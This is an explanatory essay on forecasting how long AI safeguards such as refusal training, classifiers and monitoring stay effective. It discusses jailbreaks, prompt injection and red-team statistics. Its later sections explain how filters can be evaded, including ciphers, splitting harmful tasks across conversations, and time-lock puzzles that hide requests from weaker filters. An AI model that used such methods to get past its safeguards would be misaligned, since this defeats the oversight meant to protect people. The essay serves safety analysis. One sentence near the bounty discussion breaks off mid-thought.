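# Forecasting how long AI safeguards stay effective

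## What it means for an AI safeguard to wear out

An AI safeguard is a measure that developers use to stop an AI system from causing harm or helping a person cause it. Some safeguards work at first and fail later. Unlearning, for example, is extra training given to a finished model to suppress one dangerous ability, such as knowledge useful for making a biological weapon. The treated model can lose the ability, but when other researchers gave such models a little more training, the ability came back. Fewer than 100 training examples can be enough, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

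A safeguard's shelf life is the time from deployment until it no longer meets a stated standard of protection. "Wearing out" is a slightly misleading name for this, because a filter that a developer installs in January is still the same file in June. The attackers, their tools, the model behind the filter, and the other models available change, so nobody can tell how durable a safeguard is by inspecting only the safeguard. The people who decide whether to release a model need an estimate of the safeguard's shelf life before it has run out.

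### The safeguards in use

Developers can remove material on a dangerous subject, such as virology papers, from the training data so that the model never learns it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) found that this seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. It is less clear how long the effect lasts. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, tried the method on models of proteins and reported in October 2026 that it was effective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning, which means further training on new data.

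Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests for dangerous knowledge but doesn't remove that knowledge. Developers reward the model for answers that human raters approve of, and they invent attacks and train the model to resist them. They can only train against failures they have examples of, which matters a good deal for how long the safeguard stays effective.

A system prompt takes even less work to create. It is a block of standing instructions that the developer, or a business building on the model, places before every conversation. One line can forbid a subject, and the business can rewrite that line in minutes. But the model receives both the line and the user's message as text, and only its training inclines it to rank one above the other.

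*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes classifiers as smaller AI systems that monitor an interaction and block the response when they detect a harmful request or output. Because classifiers are separate from the model, they can keep working when its refusal training fails. When a researcher got past Claude Fable 5's refusals in June 2026, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this had not disabled the classifiers.

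Account monitoring is slower because staff or programs review usage records for patterns of abuse before the developer closes the accounts responsible. To keep those records available, Anthropic made 30-day retention of customer data a condition of using Fable 5. Monitoring also depends on a visible pattern, and a patient user can make that pattern harder to see by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces across several conversations.

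Access rules determine who may use a model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the general public but gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted partners working on cyber defence.

Developers usually combine several of these measures, a strategy called defence in depth, so that a request that gets past one still meets another. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* groups safeguards by purpose. System safeguards prevent people with access to the system from getting harmful behaviour out of it, and access safeguards keep people who would misuse the system from reaching it. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two kinds effective over time, and are needed because those can become less effective without upkeep.

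### What attackers do

A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. Many jailbreaks unlock only one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. It is more serious because a project such as building a weapon requires many answers. Definitions differ slightly. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's testing, compared a universal jailbreak to a recipe for getting harmful and accurate information consistently over many interactions. UK AISI's definition requires the technique to override safeguards across a range of categories of harmful request, and by December 2025 its testers had found one in every system they had tested.

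The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and those instructions make the model act against the user. Some writers, including Bengio, Clare and colleagues, use the term more loosely for any specially built input that gets round safeguards, so a success rate for "prompt injection" may cover jailbreaks too.

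A red team, which may consist of people or programs, attacks a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses. The most useful thing to know about a red team's result is whether the attacks were adaptive, meaning that the attacker designed or tuned them against the particular defence being tested. Running through a fixed list of old attacks takes less work, but it is a much easier test for the defence to pass, since its makers have probably trained it on that list or something like it.

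An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. After publication, the developer can no longer impose classifiers, account monitoring or access rules on every copy. Refusal training stays in the published model, but anyone with the parameters can often reverse it easily.

### Four causes of wear

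The most familiar cause is that attackers find and share techniques. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues describe a cat-and-mouse game in which developers patch known weaknesses and attackers look for new ones, so a safeguard that isn't updated becomes less effective. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), a paper on a guardrail product made by Sangfor, starts from the observation that new attacks increasingly differ from the patterns a static guardrail has learned.

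Sharing jailbreaks matters as much as finding them, because it lets people use an expert's work that they could never have done themselves. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) cite research in which combinations of simple, public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks against two out of four leading models. They also cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram is training its members in jailbreaking.

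Attackers also get better tools, now including AI. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast episode from September 2026, covers AI attackers trained by reinforcement learning (repeated trial with a reward for success) and jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and then transferred to leading commercial ones. Such transfer weakens account monitoring in particular, because an attacker can perfect a technique on a private machine before using it on the real target. New tools also make old measurements out of date. If a red team needed 20 hours to break a safeguard by hand, that figure is a poor guide to how long the safeguard would withstand an automated search.

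A safeguard can also fail because the model it protects becomes more capable while the safeguard stays the same. Classifiers are kept small because they add computation to the requests they check. Suppose a developer replaces the main model with a stronger one and keeps the old classifier. The new model may be able to interpret ciphers, rare languages or roundabout phrasings that the classifier cannot, so a request in one of those forms now gets past the classifier and the model answers it. The attacker may have known the trick for years, and it failed before only because the old model could not interpret the request either.

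In August 2026, Townsend (2026) reported a similar technique in *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini*, which keeps malicious instructions encrypted until they are inside an environment the system trusts. Changes in a model's surroundings can also weaken its controls. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a paper on AI systems that operate a computer for their user, warns that as interfaces and extensions change after release, old controls can decay faster than the deployment team notices.

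Lastly, an equally capable model may appear with no protection at all. The safeguard can then keep working perfectly and still stop mattering, because the people it turns away can use the other model. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones at hacking tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The gap is not steady, though. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested a newer model from Moonshot AI that month, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found it significantly less capable than the most recent leading models. Both results cover only hacking, and the lag in other areas, such as biology, could be quite different.

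Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks uses the same idea. One example is a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw. In December 2021, that jailbreak would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Today the same jailbreak scores zero, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell and there is little value in blocking the model from finding it.

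Attackers can wear out a safeguard by sharing techniques and using better tools, but a model upgrade or a rival's release can also wear it out without any change on the attacker's side. An attacker who learned nothing for a year could still end up with access to what the safeguard had blocked. A forecaster who follows only jailbreak forums and red-team reports will therefore miss much of the risk. Upgrades and releases can be easier to predict, since a developer knows when it plans to replace its own model, and rivals sometimes announce releases in advance, as Moonshot AI did for Kimi K3's parameters.

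### The life of a defence and the life of an attack

How long a safeguard lasts is easy to confuse with how long a jailbreak lasts. Suppose a developer deploys a safeguard on 1 January, somebody finds a universal jailbreak on 1 March, and the developer fixes it on 1 June. If the standard was "no working universal jailbreak", the safeguard had a shelf life of two months and the jailbreak had a working life of three. If the developer had waited until 1 December to fix it, the jailbreak would have worked for nine months, and the safeguard would have been broken for all of them. A jailbreak's long working life is therefore not evidence that the safeguard was durable.

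A safeguard can be broken almost all the time even if each attack on it works only briefly. For example, a developer might fix every jailbreak within a day while attackers find a new one each morning.

Davies reports that the UK AISI team broke one model in about ten minutes using a public attack the team already knew. The model's safeguards were therefore ineffective against that attack from the day it was released. Breaking a second model, released six months later, took more than seven hours. Davies credits this progress to developers' effort and investment more than to models getting smarter. But the comparison covers each model only at the time the team attacked it, so it doesn't show how well either would have withstood another six months of attacks. Safeguards can improve from one model to the next even if each model's safeguards still wear out.

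Outsiders often cannot see either date. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, in October 2025 and got only an automated reply. If nobody acted on that report, the jailbreak may have kept working, and no public record would show for how long. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks that concern weapons of mass destruction, but under confidentiality agreements, and Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. This is partly why few safeguard lifetimes have been published.

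### Approval on one date, use for months afterwards

Developers and governments approve models based on tests, which measure how well safeguards work only at the time of testing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues collected developers' own figures for the success rate of prompt injection attacks on major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The success rate fell over that period, although attackers with ten tries still got through about half the time. Each figure comes from shortly after the model's release, so the data show that newer models start out more resistant, but not whether any model stayed that resistant during the months when most people were using it.

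Fable 5 was tested about as thoroughly as any model has been. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours red-teaming the model before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still thought someone would probably find one eventually, and three days after launch the US government forced it to suspend the model over a report of a much narrower bypass. This doesn't make the tests wrong, because they measured whether skilled people could break the safeguards in the weeks before June 2026. The decision to release the model also depended on how well the safeguards would hold up in September and the following spring.

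UK AISI advises developers to plan from the start for safeguards that may become inadequate as new jailbreaks develop. When a developer argues that a model is safe to release, the institute wants the argument to include a schedule for reassessing the safeguards along with the test results. Choosing to reassess after one month or twelve involves guessing, even if only implicitly, how long the safeguards will stay effective. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can at least partly correct a bad guess by repairing the safeguard or shutting off access. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so the guess made at release has to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

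## Deciding what counts as failure and how to measure it

If any bypass counts as failure, Claude Fable 5's safeguards failed in June, within three days of launch, to a narrow jailbreak that led the US government to force the model's suspension. According to the security company F5 (2026), Anthropic argued that every deployed model has narrow jailbreaks of this kind, and that one was no reason to recall a model serving hundreds of millions of people. The government lifted its restrictions after 18 days, and Anthropic put the model back on sale with an extra classifier aimed at the reported technique. If only a universal jailbreak counts as failure, the safeguards were still holding about two weeks later, in mid-July, when Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested them for FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that they tried 1,500 combinations of jailbreak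 techniques and found no universal jailbreak.

### Which failure to forecast

UK AISI advises developers to write down what their safeguards must do, and against whom, before gathering evidence about them. A usage policy that bans cyberattacks, for example, becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model. This doesn't specify how much failure is too much, since a single prohibited answer to a single user technically breaks the requirement. A forecaster can define failure in at least four ways, which can give very different dates for when the safeguards will fail.

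The strictest definition of failure is the first break by anyone. It is a poor target for forecasting because the first break nearly always comes almost immediately. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes testers getting direct answers to some malicious requests without any jailbreak. The date of a first break is also hard to observe, since criminals have no reason to report one.

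The first universal jailbreak is a more useful event to forecast, but its date depends on the share of harmful requests a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. Timm and colleagues required at least 75% of the requests in one domain. A jailbreak that works on 60% doesn't count, although an attacker with ten questions would get about six answers and could reword the other four.

Novices can usually break a safeguard only after experts have, because somebody first has to simplify an expert's technique or publish it. Sometimes there is no delay, and a safeguard fails by the novice standard as soon as the model is released. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) tested one such case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. Low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98 to 100% of the time in every domain tested, and a public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked unchanged.

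The last option is to count only breaks that give attackers something they could not get elsewhere. This is probably closest to what a government cares about. But once an unprotected model of equal ability is available, no jailbreak of the protected model can count as a failure. A forecaster who uses this standard should therefore also treat the arrival of such a model as the end of the safeguard's shelf life.

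Developers and governments haven't settled on one measure of failure. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, starts from the problem that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them across models. Until there is, each forecast needs its own definition of failure. For example, a forecaster could ask whether, by 1 June, anyone outside the company will demonstrate a technique that gets usable answers to 75% of a fixed set of biological requests for less than $500 in queries. Asking only whether the safeguards will hold until June is too vague to score.

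### Attack success rates

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack works. It is easy to produce but also easy to misread, because it depends heavily on the test. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares 15 models. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% when the attacker could send only one message, and from 7.89% to 88.30% when the attacker could continue the conversation. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% in the longer conversations, while the rates for three Amazon models fell. The multi-message rate for Grok 4.1 Fast was almost 45 percentage points lower with its reasoning mode on, so two businesses that think they are using the same model may have very different protection.

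Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests, reports the chance of a break within one attempt. In November 2026, its figures for chemical misuse were 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Attackers can try more than once. If every attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of a break after about 12 attempts on the Google model and about 50 on the OpenAI model. Real attempts aren't independent, because someone who has failed twenty times with one trick will probably fail again, and someone who finds a trick that works can keep using it.

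MLCommons, a consortium that makes benchmarks, measures a "resilience gap", which is the difference between a system's safety performance in ordinary testing and its performance under widely known jailbreaks. The gap is a reasonable check on whether a developer has kept up with public attacks. But a system that already does badly in ordinary testing may show a small gap because its performance has little room to fall.

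A success rate also doesn't show how much work the attack took. A 5% rate might come from a teenager pasting prompts from a forum or from a specialist who spent a month on the problem.

### Expert hours

Measuring how long an attacker takes provides some of that information. The ten-minute and seven-hour breaks that Davies described were both universal jailbreaks for biological misuse, and the UK AI Security Institute estimates that the seven-hour one took about 40 times as much expert effort. Once found, the two attacks performed similarly, although the expert had to invent the seven-hour one.

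It is tempting to extend the line. Another 40-fold improvement would bring the next system to about 280 hours, and one more would bring its successor to over 11,000. Two systems can't support that, and the institute warns readers not to treat its report as a forecast. Its other results show how much depends on which system and which kind of request a tester picks:

- **Developer.** Some recent systems fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours.
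- **Category of request.** The same model took much longer to break for biological misuse than for other misuse. Some classifiers cover only one category, and developers can block more freely where a subject has few harmless uses.
- **Type of access.** Experts broke open-weight models very quickly, in about the same time as the less well defended closed ones. A developer who lets customers fine-tune a closed model may add weaknesses too.

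A single forecast for all of a model's safeguards is too broad. If a company has spent a year on its biology classifier and almost no time on its fraud safeguards, one estimate of how long safeguards last can't describe both.

Expert hours are also a poor measure of what a novice could do. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. It also cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the test behind the 40-fold figure didn't check whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it. But the institute reports that its universal jailbreaks extract answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so a novice's difficulty in using the answers probably limits the risk more than inaccuracy does.

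### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard uses money as its measure instead. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and built a tool to combine them. The techniques form more than 100 million valid combinations, so the team picked 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. To count as a universal jailbreak, a combination had to work on at least half of 8 harmful requests in a domain, then on half of another 24, and finally on 75% of the full set of 72. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's July announcement, reports a total of several hundred thousand prompts.

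| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the dollar figures, because the order stayed the same under every setting the team tried. The cost estimates vary much more. For cyberattack jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, FAR.AI's headline cost is $24, which is the money the testers spent divided by the number of jailbreaks they found. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and has to pay to check that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues estimate $206 for an attacker who tries each combination on a few requests before confirming the promising ones on about a hundred, and $954 for an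 attacker who skips the quick check. The highest estimate is about 40 times the lowest, even though the model, domain and attacks are the same.

These prices cover only queries. They assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tool, which took skilled people time to build, and the formula has no term for accounts the developer closes along the way. The team also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, although it says these can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, so an attacker who uses them might spend less than $14,000. The automated graders missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks that human reviewers identified, and a third of those in biology, so the zeros in the table are a little less reassuring.

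FAR.AI based its Minimal Standard for Safeguards on the same techniques. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model that fails lacks defences that competitors already run, but one that passes may still be insecure, since the standard covers a limited list of attacks fixed in advance. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks improve, so a forecast has to name the version, because a model could meet version 1.0 for years and fail version 2.0 as soon as it is published.

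Counting queries is useful because every query to a hosted model gives the developer a chance to notice the attack. An automated search that needs a huge number of queries may get its user banned even if it costs little. The count doesn't include any work the attacker did beforehand on a private copy of an open-weight model.

### Severity

Someone can break a safeguard quickly and cheaply but gain nothing useful. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale is meant to grade how much an attacker gains. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic began work on a shared rubric with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners after the Fable 5 suspension, which it said had shown that there was no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks.

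Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain is how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Breadth is how many different offensive tasks it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the result if they think it is too low for the danger, but they can't lower it.

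A zero on capability gain ends the scoring and makes the whole jailbreak level 0, whatever it would score on the other three axes. The Log4Shell jailbreak therefore drops to level 0 once every scanner can find the flaw, because the baseline has risen, even though the model behaves as it did before.

Severity can also rise after the discovery. A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability while a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, but gets full marks once somebody posts it online. A forecast of "the first level 3 jailbreak" therefore has to specify the date of scoring as well as the date of the break. It also has to specify who does the scoring, because deciding how much a technique would help an expert hacker takes judgement, and a developer grading its own model has an interest in a low score. Anthropic's scale is still a draft, covers only hacking, and may not become the common one.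 *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a rating in the style of CVSS, the usual severity score for software flaws.

### One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours

Suppose a forecaster defines failure as the first universal jailbreak and wants to estimate the rate of such jailbreaks from a red-team result. In one bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws, participants spent about 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's classifiers and found one universal jailbreak. This gives an estimate of 1 per 3,700 hours, which is very uncertain because it rests on a single event, and a somewhat luckier group might have found three.

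The usual way to put limits on the estimate is to assume that every hour carries the same small chance of success, independently of the others. The number of jailbreaks then follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number over the whole exercise is *m*, the probability of finding one or none is

*e*^(−*m*) × (1 + *m*).

If the true expected number of failures, *m*, were above 4.74, a result at least this good for the defender would turn up less than 5% of the time. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 4.74 per 3,700 hours, or about 1 per 780 hours. A similar calculation gives a lower bound of about 1 per 72,000 hours. Even if every assumption holds, the result is consistent with a failure rate nearly five times higher than the obvious estimate of 1 per 3,700 hours, or almost twenty times lower.

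Turning hours of attack effort into dates also requires a guess about how many hours attackers work each week. If they work 500 hours a week in total, 3,700 hours take a little over seven weeks, and 780 hours take less than two. Nobody outside the developer has a good way to count those hours, and the developer sees only the attacks it recognises.

Even in an organised exercise, the hours are estimates. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an earlier bounty in which the researchers estimated the hours from usage logs and checked the result against a survey of participants. Their estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. If the 3,700-hour figure has the same relative error, the upper bound of 1 per 780 hours could range from about 1 per 540 to 1 per 1,230.

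The bigger problem is that some hours of attack effort achieve much more than others. In FAR.AI's test of Grok 4.5, 6% of random combinations of techniques were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the combinations that one experienced red-teamer built from the same techniques. An hour of that person's time is worth many hours of somebody else's. It also matters how the hours are divided. A hundred people who spend 37 hours each will mostly begin with the same public tricks and repeat much of each other's work, while one person who spends 3,700 hours learns from every failure. Once somebody publishes a working technique, the next attacker may need only minutes, so the assumption of a constant chance of success per hour no longer holds.

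For these reasons I would be wrong to trust

The bound of 1 per 780 applies to further hours like those in the bounty, from a similar crowd with similar tools. It should not be read as a worst case against a determined expert.

### When testers find nothing

Many red-team exercises, including the ones before Fable 5's launch, end without a universal jailbreak. Such a result still puts an upper bound on the rate of finding one. If the expected number of finds is *m*, the probability of finding none is *e*^(−*m*), which falls to 5% when *m* is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a team spends 3,000 hours and finds nothing, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3 per 3,000 hours, or 1 per 1,000. Timm and colleagues used this rule to get the $14,000 figure for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure is a lower limit on the cost of a random search through the same pool of techniques,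 and that pool may contain no jailbreak at all.

Statisticians call such a result a censored observation, because the failure time is known only to be later than the end of the test. Medical researchers have the same difficulty with patients who are still alive when a study ends. Suppose that testers break one safeguard after 7 hours and give up on two others after 100 hours each. Leaving out the two survivors gives an average life of 7 hours, and counting them as failures at 100 hours gives 69. If the failure rate is constant, the right method is to divide the total hours of testing by the number of breaks, which gives 207.

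Even the figure of 207 depends on why the testers stopped. The method is fair if they ran out of budget, but not if they gave up on the two safeguards because they had run out of ideas, or stopped just as an attack was starting to work. In those cases, further hours of testing would have been unlike the hours already spent.

Even when testers find a break, its date is uncertain. If a safeguard passes a test in March and fails the next one in September, it failed at some point in between, and a forecaster who records September may overestimate how long it lasted by almost six months.

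## Sorting safeguards by what their protection depends on

A forecaster who has one red-team result for a new safeguard, or none, has to borrow evidence from older safeguards. Names are a poor guide to which ones. People use "filter" for a fixed list of banned words and also for a classifier that a company retrains every week, and the list could fail in a day while the classifier lasts for months. It is more useful to ask what the protection depends on:

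1. Must the safeguard recognise harm in open-ended language?
2. Must the guarding component understand everything the guarded model understands?
3. Can an attacker practise against it unseen and at low cost?
4. Can the developer repair it after release?

A safeguard that has to recognise harm in language must handle an unlimited number of phrasings, and the text alone may not show whether a request is harmful. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) points out that an attacker and the person investigating the attack can submit the same malicious code. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reported that commercial models blocked its analysis of files from a security incident, so its staff ran an open-weight model on their own machines. A rule such as "this program cannot send payments" avoids the problem because enforcing it doesn't require interpreting language.

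How well a safeguard can interpret requests matters most when it is separate from the model, as with a small classifier that cannot decode a cipher the model can. Refusal training has no such gap, because the same model interprets and refuses the request.

Attacks are easier when attackers can practice. Someone with a private copy of a filter can try a million variations overnight without anyone noticing, while someone attacking an identity check may need a new account and a new payment card for each attempt. A break also does much less damage if the developer can fix the safeguard within a day than if the developer has already published the model.

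If a safeguard has to recognise harm or keep up with a stronger model, its protection will probably fall as capability rises, and it will fall faster if attackers can easily practise breaking it. If nobody can repair the safeguard, the first serious break ends its protection permanently.

The final column of the table below is a judgement based on the four answers, not a measurement. "Capability" in that column means the capability of both the guarded model and attackers' AI tools, since the two usually rise together.

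| Safeguard | Must recognise harm in language? | Must keep up with the model? | Cheap, unseen practice? | Repairable? | Expected change as capability rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes | No, the model applies it | Yes, on similar models | Yes, in minutes | Falls: attackers find exceptions faster, though better instruction-following offsets some of this |
| Refusal training | Yes | No, the model is the guard | Yes, on similar models | Only if hosted | Uncertain: the model recognises more disguises, but attackers search faster and the knowledge is still there |
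| Fixed filter | Yes | Yes | Yes, if copies are available | No, by definition | Falls fastest: the model learns to interpret things the filter cannot |
| Maintained classifier | Yes | Yes | Harder, since queries reach the developer | Yes | Holds while retraining keeps pace, then falls |
| Account monitoring | Yes, across a user's history | Partly | No, attempts leave records | Yes | Falls slowly: AI makes it cheaper to split up and disguise a task, but monitors improve too |
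| Identity checks | No | No | No, attempts cost accounts | Yes | Roughly level: a smarter model does not itself open an account, though AI may make forgery cheaper |
| Isolation of untrusted data | No | No | Yes, but it helps only if the design has a flaw | Yes | Roughly level: blocked actions stay blocked however clever the model is, unless AI finds a bug |
| Removal of training data | Only when choosing the data | No | Yes, if the model is open-weight | Not once published | Falls slowly: stronger models can work out more of what is missing, and retraining gets cheaper |
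| Cryptography | No | No | Yes | Partly: a new method cannot protect messages already copied | Level, then a sudden drop if someone finds better mathematics |

A safeguard can do badly on one of these questions and still last a long time. Anyone can practise on an encrypted message for as long as they like, but they will achieve very little without a new mathematical idea. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* gives the example of Peter Shor, who in 1994, before any viable quantum computer existed, discovered how one could break RSA, a common type of encryption.

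The row for refusal training is the least certain. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, argue that such training makes harmful answers rarer but not impossible. They also tested filters around several models and found that as the filters were given more computation, the rate of harmful answers fell and then levelled off above zero. But they identified harm by keyword, so some of the remaining answers counted as harmful may have been harmless. Their argument about training also doesn't establish how large the remaining risk is, which could be one answer in ten or one in a billion.

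### Why judging one answer at a time fails

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) asked in *LLM Censorship* whether a checker could reliably decide from a model's output whether to let it through. They started with programs because chatbots write a lot of code. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, such as being malicious. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory.

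*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no automatic guardrail for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer, can block all dangerous programs and only those. A guardrail can still block every dangerous program if it also blocks some harmless ones, though one that blocks everything is useless. Developers need to know how many harmless programs a guardrail has to block, but the theorem doesn't quantify this.

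*LLM Censorship* next makes an argument about codes, which holds even for short texts on ordinary computers. For any output a checker forbids, some code turns it into one the checker allows. If the user may know a code that the checker doesn't, any allowed output could be an encoded version of a forbidden one. A checker that must never let forbidden content through therefore has to block everything.

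This argument depends on the model being able to carry out whatever encoding the user describes. Models in 2023 often made mistakes at this, though a tool for running code would have helped. The argument also depends on the checker reading only the output. A checker that also reads the user's message could notice the request to encode the output.

The most important argument for forecasting concerns what Glukhov and colleagues call mosaic prompts, and it requires no code. A user who knows how a harmful thing fits together can ask for the parts in separate conversations. The parts of a malicious program may each have ordinary uses, so even a checker that judges every answer correctly will approve all of them, and making it more accurate doesn't help.

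The user has to know which parts to ask for and how to assemble them. Someone who can get a model to print any letter of the alphabet could in theory spell out the recipe for a weapon, but only if they already knew the recipe. The argument is therefore stronger for a partly trained chemist than for a complete novice. Glukhov and colleagues concluded that developers should treat this as a computer security problem and use access controls and user monitoring as well as better checkers.

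### Measuring what leaks

If no single answer is at fault, a developer needs some way to add up what a user has learned from all of them. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, did this with multiple-choice questions on dangerous subjects. If the attacker's confidence in the right answer is *p* before questioning the model and *p*′ afterwards, the leak is

*p*′ × log(*p*′ / *p*).

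With natural logarithms, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 gives a leak of about 2.0. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold but gives only 0.02, because the attacker still has almost no idea of the answer.

In one experiment, a small model attacked a larger one that had a filter on both its inputs and its outputs. With one attacking model, splitting up biology questions leaked 0.95 on average, compared with 0.43 for a standard jailbreaking method. It also triggered the filter 0.34 times per attack, compared with 1.15. In chemistry, splitting up questions with the same attacking model had an advantage so small that it could be due to chance.

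A developer can limit the total leak, but doing so makes the model less useful to honest users. Suppose the worst possible answer leaks 1 unit, and the developer wants at most 1 unit to leak over 100 independent questions. Each answer may then leak only 0.01 units on average. If the developer enforces this by withholding answers at random, the model can answer only one question in a hundred. It would withhold answers from a student with an innocent question on the same subject as often as from an attacker. Glukhov and colleagues prove that other ways of limiting the leak also make the model less useful, though the loss is smaller where the knowledge honest users want differs from what attackers want.

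### Why a weaker filter can miss a hidden request

The mosaic argument applies however capable the checker is. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies a different weakness, which arises when a filter has less computing power than the model it filters. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which locks a message so that opening it takes a chosen amount of computation.

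To make the puzzle, the attacker multiplies two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and picks a random number *r*. The solution is

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

which means squaring *r* a total of *t* times and keeping only the remainder after division by *n*. Anyone who doesn't know *p* and *q* has to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't speed this up. The attacker does know them, and can use a shortcut: first reduce the exponent 2^*t* to its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), then raise *r* to that much smaller power. The puzzle is therefore quick to make and slow to solve.

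The attacker then encrypts a harmful request, using the solution as the key. After some further processing, the puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. Language models use random digits to choose their words, so the attacker can use these digits to generate an innocent-looking prompt. The guarded model recovers the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. If the squarings take ten seconds and the filter has a tenth of a second to decide, it cannot distinguish this prompt from an ordinary one.

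The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which is standard in cryptography. It also assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model and cannot access the model's internals, and that innocent prompts vary enough to hide the digits. The biggest limitation is that the theorem shows only that *some* model can be attacked in this way. Ball and colleagues construct one that detects hidden puzzles in its prompts and follows the instructions in them, and they concede that this behaviour may be contrived. They reply that an outside body that cannot see inside the model needs a filter that works for every model. That is a good reason for a regulator to worry, but a developer that knows its own model has much less. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the theorem.

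A cruder version of the trick does work on real filters. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the work, reports that Llama Guard, a Meta filter, missed 34% of a set of jailbreak prompts in plain English and 88% of the same prompts in a simple cipher. For the attack to succeed, the model must also decode the request and comply with it.

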